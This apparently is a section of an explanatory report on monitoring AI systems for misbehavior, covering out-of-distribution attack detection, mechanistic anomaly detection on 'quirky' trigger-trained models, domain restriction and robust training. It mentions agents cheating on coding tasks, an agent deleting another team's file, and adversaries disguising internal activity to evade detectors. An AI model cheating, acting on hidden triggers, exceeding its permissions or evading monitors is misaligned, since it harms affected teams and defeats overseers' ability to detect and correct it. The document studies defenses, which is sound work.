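Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on language models must depart from normal language, which makes them OOD by definition. The results only partly support this. The best scores are for toxic language, but those datasets consist largely of tweets and online comments, while the safe prompts are requests to an assistant, so a detector could separate them partly by style. On XSTest, where harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones, the detector did little better than guessing. But style can't explain everything, because the AUROC was 0.93 on OR-Bench, which tests whether detectors wrongly flag harmless prompts that look suspicious.

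Even at the best rate in the table, a service that receives a million safe prompts a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day. The detector can also check a model's output as the model writes it, which added at most about 6% to computing time in Ganguly and colleagues' tests. But an agent that cheats on a routine coding task may produce text that looks typical too.

OOD methods can also work on a much smaller unit than a prompt. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next word or word fragment as a classification, adapts OOD scores to detect false statements in reasoning tasks, and reports strong accuracy. These scores may help people catch mistakes, but the results do not show that they would detect an agent that competently does the wrong thing.

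### Looking for unusual computation

An alternative is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. It monitors how the model produces its output and looks for unusual internal processes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that this does not require a full understanding of the model, because the method only has to detect that something unusual is happening so that people can investigate with other tools.

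Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models deliberately trained to behave in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detectors were fitted only to the models' internal activity on easy questions with four names from the first group. They then had to distinguish the two behaviors on harder questions with 12 new names from each group.

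The table gives AUROCs for two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Average" covers many combinations of detector and network layer, and "best" is the highest result among them.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
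| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic with the right detector and layer, but often close to chance elsewhere. No detector worked for every model and task. The "best" figures are also optimistic, because choosing the best combination of detector and layer requires labeled examples of the misbehavior. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs to improve before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

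They also found that detection was usually easier when the data contained only one name of each kind. A detector could then succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name rather than a different way of answering. This is a general difficulty in testing such methods, because an unusual process often comes with an unusual input.

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that misbehavior involves unusual computation, not that it happens on unfamiliar inputs, so it could in principle catch an agent that cheats on a familiar task. It still needs reliable detection, few false alarms and a safe fallback, as well as examples of normal operation that are free of misbehavior. If a model cheats in more than half of its runs, cheating is part of its normal operation. The method might also miss the CoinRun agent's failure, because the agent probably does much the same computation when it runs past a coin as when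 it runs toward one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* notes that an adversary can also disguise a model's internal activity to avoid detection.

### Limiting where the system works

Developers can instead restrict a system to a narrow range of uses. The method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* enforces this limit by training a small additional model on how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. The method needs no examples of forbidden inputs.

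This approach helps with the premises about detection and false alarms, because deciding whether a request is about news is much easier than deciding whether it resembles anything on the internet. Amodei and colleagues make a related point about "contracts", the conditions under which a system is guaranteed to work. Most machine-learning systems are guaranteed to work only if their inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which is hard to check. Amodei and colleagues recommend weaker conditions that are easier to reason about.

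Limiting where an agent can explore can also help provide a safe fallback. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore freely only where it can recover from even its worst action. Their example is a small drone that flies high enough for a person or another program to take over before it hits the ground. A software agent could similarly work on copies of files that its operators can restore.

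Restricting a system's uses does not stop it from misbehaving within them. An agent allowed only to manage disk space can still delete another team's file. The restriction also removes some of the generality that makes these systems valuable.

### Training for good behavior under change

The remaining approach is to make the system behave well in more situations, so that it relies less on detecting novelty. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them wherever they were.

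A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere in a larger area near the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Singh and colleagues' small language model improved after training on changed tasks, but it still failed most new ones.

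This approach reduces the harm from novelties that a detector misses, but it doesn't improve the detector. The developers also have to vary the right things. Moving the coin works because someone has noticed that its position and the goal always coincide. Such a pattern is easy to see in a simple game but much harder to see in the training data of a general-purpose model. Variety also doesn't stop a model from cheating on familiar tasks if training still rewards cheating. Amodei and colleagues recommend testing such systems on situations very different from any in training, and add that it probably remains important to predict when an input is too novel for the system to handle well.
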